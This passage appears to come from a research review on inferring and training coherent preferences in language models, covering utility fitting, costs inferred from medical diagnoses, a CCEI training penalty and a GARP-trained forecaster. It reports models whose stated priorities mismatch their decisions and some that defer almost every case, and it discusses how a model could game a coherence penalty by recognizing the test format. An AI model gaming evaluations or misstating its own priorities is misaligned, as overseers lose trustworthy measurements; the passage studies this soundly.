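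The utilities do predict some answers, though. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Together, the experiments suggest that fitted utilities help predict answers to questions like those used to fit them, but not how hard a model will work.

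### Costs inferred from diagnoses

An evaluator can get closer to real decisions by giving the model a task with trade-offs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. In one session, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

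The choices show how the model weighs different errors. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. The expected penalty is lowest if the model rules the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnoses it when p is above 0.5, and defers in between. An analyst who sees the probabilities at which a model switches between actions can infer the ratios between its penalties. Yamin and colleagues estimated these ratios with a logit model.

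They also asked the models which costs they would use, in general and for particular cases. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probability estimates, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
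| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were mostly poor guides to their decisions. The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less than a third of its decisions, which is worse than guessing at random among the three actions. All the models exaggerated how much more weight they gave to missed illnesses than to false alarms. Yamin and colleagues seem to have estimated the inferred costs from the same decisions, which gives those costs an advantage in this comparison, but the advantage is probably small because there were only three costs to estimate.

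A model with a high figure in the last column isn't necessarily useful. Some models deferred almost every case in some of the medical domains, and their estimated cost of deferral there was close to zero. A model that always defers would match its inferred costs perfectly but wouldn't help a doctor.

The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues included each model's earlier probability estimate in the question, the match rose to between 85 and 100 percent, but the models deferred less and so appeared to have different priorities. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in one eighth of settings with high reasoning and in a quarter with minimal reasoning.

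Even so, the inferred costs partly predicted how much a model would benefit from being told the right costs, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual benefit. This supports the view that a description of a model's preferences can be useful even if the model follows it imperfectly.

### Penalizing incoherence during training

Andrews proposes using the CCEI to train models as well as to measure them. The developer generates budget problems, has the model answer them, and adds a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the existing training objective. As in an evaluation, the developer doesn't need to know which answers are right.

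If training brings the penalty to zero and the prices avoid exact ties, some utility function explains the system's answers to those problems, just as when a system passes GARP. That function could be a bad one, so Andrews presents the penalty as a supplement to human feedback and other training signals. Andrews reports no training experiment. The closest evidence Andrews cites is that other researchers have made models' probabilities more coherent by training them on consistency.

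A model could lower the penalty without gaining useful preferences. It could always spend the same share of its budget on each good, whatever the goods are. It could learn to recognize the test format and choose consistently only there. It might not need to change if the test has many goods and few budgets, because even random choices usually pass such a test. A penalty based on random utility, applied to choices from listed options, would even reward a model for answering at random.

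The penalty can also entrench bad preferences. It falls with any move towards consistency, and the consistent behaviour closest to the model's current behaviour may not be what the developer wants. Suppose a model usually values lives in different countries unequally but sometimes treats them as equal. Training could remove the contradictions by changing either set of answers, but there are fewer equal-value answers to change, so it may change those and leave the model consistently valuing lives unequally.

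Another weakness of the CCEI as a training signal is that a single purchase usually determines it, so the penalty helps the model improve only one purchase at a time. An index that adds up many contradictions would give more guidance, but most such indices are harder to compute. Aguiar and Kashaev also note that the penalty might interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways, and that the developer has to decide how much weight to give it.

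Any score the developer trains on stops being an independent check on the model. A better check would use different questions and a different index. For example, after training on grocery budgets, the developer could test the model with a swaps index on lists of job applicants. The developer should also measure whether the model still responds to prices and to the user's instructions, since a model that ignores both can be perfectly consistent.

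### A forecaster trained on rational shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev use GARP to produce training data instead of a penalty. They simulated 50,000 shoppers who each divide a fixed budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. For each purchase, a program draws random spending shares and keeps them only if the shopper's history still satisfies GARP. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon system that forecasts time series, on these histories and then used it to forecast the choices of the 154 people in the panel mentioned in the last section.

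The model saw each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the later ones. Compared with the original Chronos-2, fine-tuning reduced the error in predicting the next bundle by 31 percent, and the average error over the next 5, 10 or 15 bundles by 17 to 18 percent. It improved the ten-bundle forecasts for 121 of the 154 people, even though most of the 154 violated GARP themselves.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from rationality. The simulated shoppers also spend their whole budget every time, and the model could have learned from that alone that people with a fixed amount to spend buy less of a good when its price rises. Fine-tuning another copy on shoppers who spend their whole budget at random, without the GARP filter, would separate the two effects. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with random purchases, but not with a model trained on such purchases.

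The experiment also doesn't test whether training makes a model's own choices more coherent. Chronos-2 predicts what other people will buy and has no budget of its own. An accurate forecast for an inconsistent shopper should reproduce the shopper's contradictions. To test coherence, researchers would have to fine-tune a language model on consistent choices and then score its own choices from menus it hadn't seen in training.
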